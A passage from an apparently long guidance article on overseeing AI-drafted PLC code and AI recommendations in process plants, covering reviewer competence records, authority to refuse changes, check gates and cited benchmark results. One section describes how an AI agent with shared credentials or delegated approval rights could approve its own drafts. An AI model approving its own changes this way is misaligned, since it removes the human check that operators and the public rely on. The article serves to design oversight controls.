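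Fully reassessing the engineer after every update would be excessive. If the supplier has only rearranged the menus, a note in the file is enough. If the assistant now rewrites whole blocks, the engineer should repeat the practical test on whole blocks before she approves one. She may also need to repeat the test after a change to the process, such as a larger pump that takes longer to start. None of this works if the supplier hosts the model and updates it without warning, so the purchase contract should require notice of updates.

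### What AI adds to the training

A reviewer needs to know how the particular tool goes wrong, but can do the job well without knowing how a neural network learns. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same request can produce different code each time. A reviewer who has approved one draft therefore knows little about the next, even if the request is identical. Predictive models can drift, which means they become less accurate as new data departs from the data they learned from, for example after a change to the production process. CISA also warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. The best training material is a plant's own collection of wrong outputs, especially the ones that looked right.

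Training should also cover the conditions under which the tool was tested. A model that recommends chlorine doses, for example, might have been tested at flows of 200 to 600 cubic metres an hour and water temperatures between 5 and 20 degrees. A card on the control desk can list those ranges, but reviewers will find it harder to recognise a condition that no instrument displays, such as a new treatment chemical or a sensor that a technician has moved. An assessor can describe ten situations and ask which are outside the tested conditions. A reviewer who says they would have to ask about two of them may be safer than one who answers all ten confidently.

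Checking an output often takes only simple arithmetic. A dose of 1.2 milligrams per litre equals 1.2 grams per cubic metre, so a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour needs 1.2 × 500 = 600 grams of chlorine an hour. If the model recommends 6,000, the operator can reject the figure without knowing how the error arose. However, if the operator takes the 500 from the flow meter that also feeds the model, a meter error will affect both figures and the check won't reveal it. The operator can check the flow independently by shutting a tank's outlet and timing the rise in water level. If the level in a tank with a floor area of 250 square metres rises by one metre in half an hour, the tank is receiving 500 cubic metres an hour.

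CISA acknowledges that people may struggle to understand how a model reached a decision. The criterion "can test the output" is therefore better than "can explain the model", which few people could honestly meet.

Operators must also be able to run the process without the AI. HSE's *Competence assurance*, a set of questions and notes for its inspectors, points out that upsets, emergencies and maintenance may need more rigorous training than daily operation because they are less frequent. Operators should therefore practise taking over in difficult conditions, such as when a storm has muddied the river and the model has just changed the dose. Code reviewers should similarly practise restoring the last approved program and writing the change by hand.

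Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a contributor to the US committee on safety instrumented systems since 1994, calls it "inevitable" that language models will write code for safety PLCs, though he had not yet tried it himself. He expects one engineer to take a project from risk analysis to finished program, with less division between the people who specify, write and verify it. If he is right, each engineer will need to be competent in more areas, and fewer colleagues will know the program well enough to catch a mistake.

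### Manual skill and practice records

CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment safely by hand. HSE describes a similar decline in general terms, in which people become so practised that they work almost automatically. They then lose sight of their limitations without realising it as technology changes or bad habits develop, and long service doesn't protect them from this.

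Code reviewers can lose skill too. An engineer who once wrote ten programs a year and now only corrects drafts gets plenty of practice at reading code, but little at working out from scratch what a program has to do. She probably relies on that second skill to notice a missing case, since nothing on the screen shows her that code is missing.

A plant can answer the concern with practice records if they are detailed enough. An entry that reads "Manual operation, four hours" is too vague. It should describe the task, the conditions, any help the person needed and the result, and confirm that the AI was off. If an operator logs four manual sessions in a year, all on quiet weekday mornings, the records show that he can keep a steady process running, but not that he could restart the plant after a power failure. HSE's inspectors ask whether reassessment targets critical tasks that people seldom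 perform.

The plant's own results are the best guide to how often people should practise. If operators can restart the simulated plant unaided after three months but need prompting after six, six months between sessions is too long. Beginners can make mistakes on a simulator without affecting the real process, but its settings must match the current plant, or people will practise on an outdated version of it.

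### How much each kind of record proves

HSE's inspectors look for "Evidence of training AND assessment" (capitals in original). An attendance list covers only the training, since it shows only that a person was in the room or that someone used their login.

A written test shows that the person knew certain things on a certain day. It is stronger evidence if the file includes the questions and some weeks passed between the course and the test. It still gives little indication of whether the person would find a fault in unfamiliar code at the end of a shift.

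Observed performance is much stronger evidence of competence because it shows the person doing the actual task. The record should identify the observer, the material and the standard for passing. The weakness of observation is that people take more care when someone is watching.

A record of past reviews can be the best evidence, because HSE's definition requires good performance "on a regular basis", which one observation cannot show. But the record must include an independent check of the reviews, listing the faults the reviewer missed as well as those she found. Without that check, the observed test is better evidence. One way to check is to plant known faults in the review material.

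The US training record can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the training was verified. An entry such as "Employee signed the sheet" adds almost nothing to an attendance list, but "Employee shut down the simulated reactor without prompting, observed by the shift supervisor" is good evidence of a skill.

### A competence matrix for three roles

A competence matrix sets out what each role requires. The one below covers a controls engineer who reviews drafted code, an operator who decides on recommendations, and a process engineer who approves the limits on what an AI system may do. The twelve-month intervals are a starting point and do not come from any standard.

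| | Code reviewer | Operator | Approver of operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant knowledge | How the equipment starts, stops and fails | Normal and upset conditions on this unit | Hazards at each limit; which protections work independently of the AI |
| AI knowledge | What the tool can alter; its past errors | Tested conditions; signs of drift | Test results at and beyond the limits |
| Independent check | Traces code to the requirement; simulates abnormal sequences | Uses a second sensor or a hand calculation | Recalculates the limits; tests the fallback |
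| Work without the AI | Restores the old program; writes the change by hand | Runs the unit manually, including in an upset | Specifies who takes over and how fast |
| Minimum evidence | Observed review of unfamiliar programs with known faults | Observed simulator session; practice log | Limits set for a past case, with an independent check |
| Reassessment | 12 months; new model, mode or type of equipment | 12 months; retrained model, new raw material or sensor | 12 months; new model, or a process change that affects the limits |

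The working copy of the matrix names each person and gives their result, restrictions and expiry date. Generowicz describes five grades, from novice to mastery. For review work, "may", "may under supervision" and "may not" are easier to audit, because an auditor can check each approval directly against the reviewer's grade. HSE would extend the matrix to managers, up to director level. This is useful because a manager who allows ten minutes for a two-hour review can do as much damage as an incompetent reviewer.

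### Contractors, vendor engineers and AI specialists

HSE gives a plant three options for suppliers' staff. The plant can bring them into its own competence system, satisfy itself that the supplier has an effective one, or delegate part of the work and check that the supplier does it. If it delegates, the plant remains responsible for being confident in the result. HSE also recommends auditing the supplier's arrangements where practicable and considering whether to keep copies of individual records. The copies are particularly useful if the supplier loses the contract and stops responding.

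In the US, OSHA requires a contractor's employer to keep the same three-part training record that the plant keeps for its operators, and requires the plant to check periodically that the contractor complies. These duties apply to maintenance, renovation and similar specialty work "on or adjacent to" a covered process. An engineer who edits code remotely may fall outside that wording, so the plant should put the same requirement in the contract.

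A vendor's engineer is a poor choice as the only reviewer of an AI tool's output. They may not know, for example, that a particular valve sticks in cold weather, and their employer benefits if the tool looks good. However, they usually know the tool better than anyone at the plant and may be the best person to explain how it fails. HSE advises companies to keep "intelligent customer" capability, meaning that their own staff know enough to manage and oversee the work they buy. For an AI tool, the plant needs at least one employee who can question the vendor's test results.

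A reviewer who knows AI but not the plant may also miss how the plant can fail. HSE notes that some skills, such as making connections from a wiring diagram, transfer almost completely, but others don't. Someone competent to write engine management software for a vehicle may not know how a computer-controlled suspension system fails, even though both are in the same industry. Likewise, a data scientist can tell whether a furnace model is operating outside its training data without knowing what happens if the air valve closes too quickly.

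The simplest solution is to give the data scientist a separate, narrower authorisation to advise on the model. A process engineer then reviews the recommendation and decides whether to make the change. The engineer must understand the advice well enough to act on it or refuse the change, because signatures from two partly competent people do not amount to a competent review.

### Common failures and their traces

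Weak arrangements can have legal consequences. HSE has issued improvement notices, which are formal orders to fix a problem, about establishing a competence framework during a major reorganisation and after a major incident. Engineers can find evidence of most of the failures below before an inspector does.

| Failure | How it shows in the records |
|---|---|
| A certificate takes the place of an assessment | A certificate on file, but no site criteria and no assessor's name |
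| The test measures short-term memory | Course and test on the same day, with nearly identical scores |
| The tool has changed since the assessment | A model version newer than the one in the authorisation |
| Reviewers work outside their scope | Approvals for equipment that their authorisation does not cover |
| The assessment has lapsed | Approvals dated after the expiry date |
| The plant catches up just before an audit | Dozens of assessments in one week after a long gap, in similar wording |
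| Practice avoids difficult conditions | Logs of steady daytime running only |
| Assessors are not independent | Two engineers who sign each other's assessments |
| Nobody has checked the contractor | A contractor's approvals on file, but no competence record or supplier audit |

Several of these lapses are visible only when someone compares the assessment dates, model versions and approvals. Sorting all three by date is tedious, but it takes only an afternoon and exposes most of the lapses.

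Auditors should also question a set of records that shows no gaps in anyone's competence. HSE's assessment record has places for restrictions, supervision and action plans because assessments often find such gaps. If forty people have all met every criterion at the first attempt for three years, either the criteria are too easy or the assessors are signing the records without watching people work.

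## Showing that the reviewer could stop the change

A competent reviewer may lack authority, which is the formal, technical and practical power to refuse or stop a change. At the hypothetical water works, a capable shift technician approved a program that the production manager could have downloaded without him. More training would not have given the technician the authority to stop it.

Each kind of authority can exist without the others. The works could give the technician a signed letter of appointment but leave the manager's download permission in place. It could also remove that permission and still have a technician who approves everything because the last person to delay a start-up was given worse shifts. Evidence that nobody will punish a refusal is much harder to get than a signed letter.

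### The appointment

The reviewer's formal authority comes from a signed appointment letter that states its scope and expiry date. For the engineer who reviews pump programs, it might read: "May refuse or stop any change to pump-sequence programs at the north works. Nobody may download such a program without her approval, except under the emergency procedure. Valid until 30 June 2027." The second sentence matters most because it binds other people, including the production manager, so someone more senior should sign the letter.

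British nuclear sites offer a good model because many people on a site have to be competent, but only some of them hold authority over safety-related operations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to the sites' licences. Condition 12, as printed in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), allows only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" to perform duties that may affect the safety of operations. In appropriate cases, the site must also appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations that may affect plant safety.

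ONR's inspectors use its guide to the condition, *Licence Condition 12*, reissued in January 2026. They may check that each duly authorised person has a current appointment letter, whether it limits what the person may do, and how the site manages those limits. They look for a register that lists the name, duties and qualifications for each post, and for a way to withdraw an appointment. They also walk round the plant with the people concerned, ask them to explain their role and compare the answers with the written description. A factory could copy most of this with a short register, a few letters and an afternoon's walk. It would also have to state that the reviewer may refuse a modification, because Condition 12 doesn't expressly give anyone that right.

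The North American electricity standard PER-001 came closer to that right by requiring the organisations that run the grid to give control-room operators the responsibility and authority to act in real time to keep it stable. The proof was interviews with the operators and documents, mainly job descriptions and operating procedures. The procedures had to make clear that operators could act, even by cutting off customers, without first getting a superior's approval. An auditor can similarly ask code reviewers whom they would have to phone before refusing a change.

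The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes these standards, has since retired PER-001, so an auditor can borrow its method but cannot cite it as a requirement. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved revised operating standards in Order No. 817. According to FERC (2015), the transmission operations standards mainly cover the responsibilities and authorities of transmission operators.

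Both regimes include interviews, which are useful because people can have a power without knowing it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four small workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. One of the main things participants wanted was a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities.

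### The permissions

A reviewer has technical authority when system permissions make release impossible without their approval. The plant can show this with a dated export of every account that can download to the controller and, as better evidence, the record of a test in which someone tried to download an unapproved program and failed.

Lists of accounts miss some of the ways to put code on a controller, such as a vendor's remote connection, an old laptop with the programming software on it or a restore from backup. An administrator could also give the production manager download rights on Monday and remove them on Tuesday, and an export of the list on Wednesday would not show the change. The file therefore needs the history of permission changes, and the administrator should not report to the production manager. If a PLC cannot require an approval, its key switch can block downloads instead,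 provided that the reviewer holds the key and someone has counted the spare keys.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system. Its examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that by default ignores what the person does. The technician's power to reject a program at the water works was a pseudo-option. The paper distinguishes pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a production line for no reason. Refusing a change is a real option in this sense even if it loses a day's output, provided that someone would dare to refuse.

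### An AI agent's credentials

An AI agent that drafts a change must not be able to approve it. At the water works, the shared login "ENG1" would have let the agent do so. The agent needs its own account that can only save drafts, not approve or download programs, create accounts or edit review records.

This is harder to arrange when the agent works inside an engineer's own session, because the control system logs every action under the engineer's name. Approval should therefore require something the agent cannot supply, such as a physical token the reviewer has to touch.

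Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose rules for authority that people delegate to agents. Each delegation has a scope and an expiry date, the person can revoke it, and it may never exceed the authority of whoever granted it. The design is an architecture proposal without test results. The rules are sensible, but they would not stop an agent from approving its own draft. If a reviewer with approval rights tells an agent to "finish the pump change", the agent could approve the change without exceeding her authority. The plant needs a further rule that nobody may delegate approval to software, including to a second agent that would approve the first one's drafts.

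Sharma and Shah also point out that ordinary logs can record every call an agent makes without showing who delegated the task to it. The plant can fix this by logging the name of the person who set the task alongside the agent's identity.

### Whether anybody dares to refuse

A reviewer's practical authority to stop a change depends on having information about it, being independent of the person who wants it released, and being protected if refusing it reduces production. Access lists don't show whether a reviewer meets any of these conditions.

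The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* lists the belief that operators always have real authority to override a system as a common mistake about human oversight. Operators may hold back because they feel unqualified to challenge the system, or because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right.

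Most of the EDPS's cases come from public services, but one applies easily to a factory. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the power to override it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who checked only whether advisers were entitled to override the algorithm would have missed these obstacles.

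A reviewer needs to see the exact change, the reason for it and the test results. If the only description of the change comes from the AI system that drafted it, she depends on that system for the information she needs to reject its work. The plant should use ordinary software to compare the old and new versions, give her the comparison, and keep a record that she opened it.

Independence depends mostly on separation of duties, which means that the person who wants a change, the person who approves it and the person who controls the permissions are different people. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. The plant equivalent is a reviewer who is also the project engineer and has promised a start-up by Friday. A small plant with two controls engineers can have them review each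 other's changes, as long as neither engineer's bonus depends on the start-up date. Otherwise, it could borrow a reviewer from another site.

A manager's wishes can influence a reviewer even without an order. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, in which employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. A written promise that nobody will suffer for an honest refusal is worth having, but it is weak evidence alone. What happened to the last person who refused is better evidence, including their next appraisal, shifts and overtime.

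Paperwork can also discourage refusals. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after overriding a system may accept an output they doubt, because they don't think they could justify the override. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a two-page form, the plant gives reviewers an incentive to approve. Requiring one sentence of reasons for either decision would be fairer.

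Under Condition 13 of the nuclear licence, a site that intends to reject advice from its nuclear safety committee must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. This requirement is weaker than a veto because the site can still reject the advice, but it stops the site from doing so quietly. A factory that wants to allow appeals against refusals could have the production manager send written reasons to a director outside production. The refusal should stand until that director has taken competent advice and decided.

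### Four conditions, and what records can show

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person must meet four conditions to oversee a system effectively. Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means that they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control means that they can choose any available course of action and carry it through, which an exhausted or very bored person may be unable to do. Fitting intentions mean that they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests.

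The EDPS adopts the list but describes the third condition as agency, the ability to override a decision when appropriate. That description fits a reviewer who is afraid to override a decision better than one who is tired. The list omits formal authority because a signed letter gives a reviewer causal power only if other people honour it and the control system lets the reviewer act.

| Condition | Records that support it | What the records leave open |
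|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Access list, permission history, failed test download | Whether there is a route to the controller that nobody listed |
| Epistemic access | Files opened, test results supplied, competence assessment | Whether the reviewer understood this change |
| Self-control | Shift length, number of reviews that day | Whether she was concentrating |
| Fitting intentions | Reporting line, bonus terms, treatment of people who refused | What she wanted |

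Only causal power can come close to being proved. Records can rule out an obvious conflict of interest, but they show little else about a reviewer's intentions. Interviews help a little if the reviewer's manager is not in the room. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough for a given use, so a plant that claims to "meet the four conditions" should explain what level it chose and why.

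### One approver or two

The EDPS describes two ways to have a second person check a decision. The two people can work in sequence, where one decides and the other confirms or challenges it, or in parallel, where each decides without knowing the other's view so that the first judgement doesn't influence the second. For most program changes, one independent reviewer is probably enough, and a second makes sense where a fault could injure someone.

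A second approver adds authority only if either approver can block the release. If the system accepts the first response from either, the person who wants the change can pick the more lenient approver, and the plant would be better off with a single reviewer. Two approvers who report to the same production manager add little independence. One person should always be able to stop a process that is already running.

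### When the reviewer is away

Somebody will want a change released while the reviewer is on holiday, so the plant should name a deputy in advance, with the same kind of appointment and competence assessment. The person who wants the change should have no say in who is chosen. If neither the reviewer nor the deputy is available, the change must wait. Some approval software releases a change automatically when nobody responds within a set time. The plant should switch that feature off, because it releases changes that nobody has approved.

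The duty roster belongs in the file. In the electricity industry, NERC's *PER-003-2*, a standard on operators' credentials, accepts similar records as evidence: a list of real-time posts, the operators assigned to them, their certificates with expiry dates, and work schedules or logs that show who was on duty. An auditor can use these records to check whether the person who approved a change was in charge at the time.

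### What an emergency bypass must leave behind

A plant sometimes has to act before a reviewer can look at a change. Lost production alone is not an emergency, and true emergencies seldom require new AI-drafted code because operators can usually stop the process or restore the last approved program. There are exceptions, such as a water works that can't simply stop supplying water.

Under Condition 13 of the nuclear licence, a site may get urgent safety advice without a full committee meeting, but only by a procedure that the committee has considered and ONR has approved beforehand. Similarly, the reviewer at a factory should help write the bypass procedure, and nobody should be able to change it on the day it is used.

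For each bypass, the plant should record who used it and when, the danger that justified it, the attempts to reach the reviewer and her deputy, and the exact versions before and after the change. The extra permission should expire automatically within hours. The reviewer then examines the change by the next working day at the latest and decides whether to keep, alter or reverse it. The file should record that decision as a late review, never as an approval before release. The plant also has to count its bypasses. The water works had nine in six months and would struggle to show that all of them were emergencies.

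### What past refusals prove

A refusal that held is some of the best evidence of authority, particularly if the plant lost time or money because of it. Suppose the reviewer rejected a pump program on the last day of a shutdown, the restart slipped by a day, and the controller's log shows no download until she had approved a corrected version. That single case supports all three kinds of authority. A refusal over a spelling mistake in a comment is much weaker evidence, because nobody had a reason to resist it. The auditor should check every refusal against the controller's log, since a later download of the same version is evidence that the reviewer lacked authority.

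People also refuse when refusing achieves nothing. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI system offered each participant six, four, two or one action. Participants could also reject every action, but this could not resolve the situation. Those offered a single action did so most often, in 22 of 700 decisions, compared with 6 to 11 of 700 in the other groups. These numbers are small, and the paper gives the total number of rejections as 50 in one place and 44 in another, but they are a good reason not to treat a count of refusals as a measure of authority.

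A file with no refusals is harder to interpret. The drafts may have been good, there may have been only a few, or the reviewer may settle her objections by phone before anyone submits a change. She may also have learned not to object. The refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. To test technical authority without waiting for a real dispute, the plant can stage one on a spare controller, where the reviewer withholds approval and colleagues try to load the program through every account and route they know. To test practical authority, an auditor can ask the reviewer and the production manager separately what would happen if the reviewer refused a change an hour before a deadline. If their answers differ, the auditor should accept the one that gives the reviewer less authority until evidence disproves it.

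### The objection about blame

This paperwork could protect the company by shifting blame to the reviewer. After an accident, the company can produce a letter that gave her the power to refuse and a signature that shows she didn't use it, even if she had only ten minutes to decide and a manager standing beside her. The EDPS warns against making such people scapegoats. It wants investigators to ask why the system allowed so many alerts or why the procedures gave too little guidance, instead of why the human controller failed to stop the fault.

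In the final flight of the drone experiment, every available action led to a crash. Participants who had only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and also felt that they had known less and had less influence on the outcome. The participants were not experts and no real drone crashed, so the result concerns how responsible people feel and cannot establish who is responsible. But it fits the argument by Sterz and colleagues that a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On that view, a reviewer who had no power to stop a change is not morally responsible for it, even if they signed it off. Sterz and colleagues caution that the law may define responsibility differently.

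A more worrying result from the same experiment is that people with two actions to choose from felt about as responsible as people with six. Faas and colleagues warn that this may tempt designers to offer pseudo-choices. A plant could probably make its reviewers feel responsible by adding a "Reject" button that has no effect.

The objection is therefore strong against a file that contains only letters and signatures, but much weaker if the file also contains the failed test download, the permission history and the reviewer's workload. These records would help clear a reviewer who could not have acted. The file should also name the people who set her deadline, granted the permissions and decided how many reviewers to employ, since they share responsibility for what she was able to do.

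To further protect the reviewer, the approval form should offer "could not check" next to "approve" and "refuse", and that answer should block the release as a refusal does. She should also be able to keep a copy of every objection she raises, because the company will control all the other records after an accident.

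## Placing checks between the AI's output and the live process

Even a competent reviewer with the power to refuse a change usually judges it on a screen, before it has moved any equipment. Plants therefore place checks, or gates, between a draft and live operation, so people have several chances to stop a faulty change. At the hypothetical water works, the AI-drafted change to the standby chlorine pump's program would go through ten gates.

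| Gate | Faults it can catch | Faults it cannot catch | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | Gaps and contradictions | A mistaken belief about the plant that everyone shares | Process engineer | Approved requirement |
| AI output | None; this step only fixes the version | All | Engineer who submits the draft | Saved draft, prompt and model version |
| Automated code checks | Syntax errors, wrong data types, breaches of written rules | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Controls engineer, by preset criteria | Check log for that version |
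| Independent human review | Missing cases, a misread requirement | Timing effects that are hard to follow on paper | Reviewer | Decision with reasons |
| Simulation | Wrong sequences, poor response to simulated failures | Differences between the model and the plant | Reviewer | Scenarios, expected and actual results |
| Factory acceptance test | Faults that appear only on the real type of controller | Site wiring, real process behaviour | Plant's project engineer | Signed results, open faults |
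| Site acceptance test | Crossed wires, wrong sensor scaling | Upsets too dangerous to stage | Site engineer and operations | Signed results, open faults |
| Management-of-change approval | Effects on other equipment, procedures and staff | Coding faults, as approvers seldom read code | Authorised manager | Approved change request |
| Pre-startup review | Unfinished work, untrained operators, a bypass left on | Design faults that earlier gates missed | Operations manager | Signed checklist |
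| Watched first operation | Unexpected behaviour under real load | Conditions that do not arise during the watch | Operator with power to stop | Trends and observation log |

The order of the checks varies a little. A plant usually opens the change request before anyone drafts code, then signs the request near the end. The site test runs the program on the real controller, so the request must first authorise a test download with the chlorine line isolated. The final approval then releases the same version.

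### A requirement that somebody can check

The requirement "Start the standby pump when the main pump fails" is too vague. It has to state how many seconds without flow count as a failure, what happens if the flow sensor is faulty, and whether an operator's stop command overrides the automatic start. If any of these is missing, the assistant will guess and write code for that case that looks as tidy as the rest.

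Requirements contain mistakes even when specialists write them carefully. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 simulated plant tasks to test language models, then revised 18 after four practitioners reviewed the set. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised 53 of the 117 test problems in an existing benchmark, correcting wrong constants, contradictions and thresholds that had no basis, and clarifying vague requirements. Someone who knows the process should approve the requirement before anyone prompts the AI, because once a draft exists, it is tempting to adjust the requirement to fit it.

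The engineer then saves the AI's output as a numbered version, so that every later check refers to the same file. In SemaPLC, a system that writes and tests PLC code, any edit cancels all earlier check results, and the delivered file must match the last successfully compiled version byte for byte. At the water works, this rule would have exposed the timer that was shortened when a colleague asked for tidier comments. Tu and colleagues cancel all the results because they don't want to rely on the AI to predict which checks an edit affects. Repeating the automated checks takes a few minutes, but repeating a human review takes longer, so late cosmetic edits are best avoided.

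A plant can also decide how far the assistant may go toward changing the live process. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant with graduated access to tools, from chat up to deployment, in which the engineer controls every step that has real-world effects.

### What automated checks find and miss

A lookup table is enough to catch some faults, so reviewers should not have to spend time on them. Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026), in *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, examined 883 AI-written Python scripts for communicating with PLCs. Of these, 180 (20.4 per cent) loaded a communication library that did not suit the intended controller. The figure was 14.2 per cent under a stricter count, which covered only scripts for a single vendor's equipment and required the script to use the library to communicate. Existing checks test whether a library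 exists, so all 180 scripts might pass them.

Compilation, which turns the program into a form the controller can run, finds many more faults but is weak evidence that the program will behave correctly. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, asked eight language models to write 301 small programs in Structured Text, a PLC language that resembles Pascal. They used direct prompts and three more elaborate methods, which gave 9,632 results. About 84 per cent compiled, and 72 per cent also behaved correctly, so roughly one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong. With direct prompts, the models succeeded in 87 per cent of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49 per cent of those with more than 80.

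Chen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if all its outputs matched the reference program's after every scan (one pass through the control loop). They then retested 157 faulty programs, comparing outputs less often. Comparing only the final outputs missed 98 of them, and comparing outputs at every fifth scan missed 34. A pump program that briefly sends a stop command and then recovers would pass a test of only the final outputs. Test reports should therefore state how often outputs were recorded, which suppliers' reports may leave out.

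A human reviewer sorted the same 157 faults, all in programs that had compiled and run to the end. In 43 the program updated its outputs wrongly, in 35 it had faulty arithmetic or limits, and in 25 it had the wrong timing or called its parts in the wrong order. Most of the rest concerned resets, stored values, detecting a change in a signal, or starting values. Three were only rounding differences. A second annotator sorted a sample of 40 and agreed on 33. These categories would make a good checklist for the reviewer at the water works, where the program has a timer, a reset and a stored fault signal.

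Formal verification goes further than testing because it tries to prove mathematically that a program always has a stated property. But it can be inconclusive for programs that use timers, as pump programs do. When Tu and colleagues examined programs from their system, the verification tools gave inconclusive results for all 174 properties of 32 programs that contained a common type of timer. Such a result is neither a pass nor evidence of a fault, so it can't be recorded accurately in a log that offers only "pass" and "fail".

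The checks can also contain the same mistake as the code. Kim and colleagues found this when an AI workflow produced both a program for handing a workpiece to a receiver and the properties for checking it. Both required the receiver to confirm receipt before the gripper let go. In the simulated plant the gripper had to let go first, so the program passed its checks and then waited for ever for the confirmation. In *SafeFlow*, a project with Siemens, Jelidi, Kajmakovic and colleagues report that AI-generated test code for PLCs was 93 per cent correct, which leaves several wrong tests in every hundred. At the water works, somebody should write the expected results from the requirement without first seeing the AI's code or tests.

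Combining checks helps, but people are still needed. Chen and colleagues ran a reconstruction of SemaPLC with one model, GPT-4o, on their own tasks. The reconstruction accepted 75 programs as finished, but six of them failed the scan-by-scan comparison.

### What people find, and what simulation adds

ABB tested human review on larger pieces of work. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to turn written requirements for 65 plant sections, covering units such as reactors and distillation columns, into control diagrams, then compared the results with diagrams that experts had checked. The model made 98.6 per cent of the main control connections correctly, but it got 5 of 173 alarm settings wrong by inventing a value or leaving out a specified one. Experts also rejected a feedback signal the model had routed from a valve back to its controller. However, human review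 showed that most mismatches in the choice of blocks were acceptable alternatives, because the written requirements were incomplete or ambiguous.

Koziolek and colleagues estimate that checking one section's logic takes a median of 43 minutes, and up to 115. They exclude this time from their headline saving of 94 to 96 per cent of human labour, reasoning that hand-drawn diagrams need the same check. Including it for both methods reduces the saving to between 63 and 72 per cent. That range is also uncertain, because they estimated manual drafting time as two to three times the checking time. A plant that cut its engineering hours by the headline figure would leave no time for checking.

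General software offers another item for the reviewer's checklist. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers traced 212 AI-generated changes by hand and compared them with the human versions. One type of fault was the partial fix, where a problem needed correction in several places and the model had dealt with only some. In a PLC program, the assistant might lengthen the timer for pump A and leave the copied block for pump B alone. A comparison of old and new code would not highlight the forgotten block. (How many such faults a particular reviewer finds is something the plant has to measure.)

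Simulation can reveal faults that are hard to see in code, because the simulated equipment takes time to move. Kim and colleagues connected AI-written programs to a simulated plant that returned sensor signals after each scan. In one example, the program commands a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, though still within its specified range, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, so someone reading the code could easily approve it.

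The tasks covered 473 combinations of job and operating conditions, and six models each had one attempt to write the programs, without tools. GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of the easy cases but 24.5 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs shared equipment. Four workflows that added checks and repairs did not consistently improve the results. Even when programs passed a basic check of format and input-output connections, 31 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model, ended in failure or broke a safety rule. The check was weaker than compilation, and the 88 per cent figure came from the older GPT-4o, so a plant should not treat these figures as error rates for its own tool.

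A program can also complete its task unsafely. Kim and colleagues therefore scored completion and safety violations separately, and simulation reports should do the same. Otherwise, a report could list "Standby pump started: pass" for a run in which both pumps dosed the water at once for ten seconds.

Tu and colleagues measured what each kind of check added when one model worked on 65 tasks inside existing PLC projects. They scored how closely the programs' outputs matched a reference, from 0 to 100. The score was 23 without checks, 30 after the AI reviewed its code against the requirement, 44 with compilation and 54 with tests on a running program. In one refinery task, a controller had to use a set point of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. The draft compiled, but when the test forced a low flow, the output was 2,500. The system corrected the draft and repeated the checks.

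All these results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and Kim and colleagues had not validated their simulated plant against measurements from physical equipment. If the water works' simulator shows chlorine flow three seconds after a pump starts, but the real pipe takes twelve, a program that stops waiting after ten will pass in simulation and fail on the real plant. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming*, which compared 21 prompting techniques on 25 industrial examples, lists real-time behaviour, communication delays and recovery from physical faults as needing tests on real hardware.

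### From the test bench to the first day

A factory acceptance test runs the program on the intended controller, usually at the supplier's premises and with simulated signals. For a PLC already in service, the plant could test on a spare of the same model. This might show that the new block runs so slowly that the controller exceeds its scan time. The site acceptance test uses the real wiring and can show, for instance, that a technician connected the "pump running" signal the wrong way round. Armenta tells control engineers that these tests apply in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

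The manager who gives management-of-change approval considers the plant around the change. For example, the two pumps may share a power supply, a problem that correct code can't fix. For highly hazardous chemicals, the US process safety rule requires the management-of-change procedure to address the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who authorises it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", but new logic doesn't qualify, even if the AI's summary describes it as a tidier version of the old logic.

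The same rule requires a pre-startup review when a modification is significant enough to change the plant's process safety information. The reviewers confirm, among other things, that the equipment meets its design specification, that procedures are in place and that operators have completed their training. The review mostly catches forgotten work, such as a test bypass that an engineer meant to remove.

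Before the first operation, the works needs to decide how long staff will watch the new program and what would end that period early. A standby pump program does almost nothing on a normal day, so a week of watching normal operation wouldn't test it. Somebody has to switch off the main pump deliberately, with an operator ready to start the standby pump by hand and the old program ready to restore.

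### When the change touches a safety system

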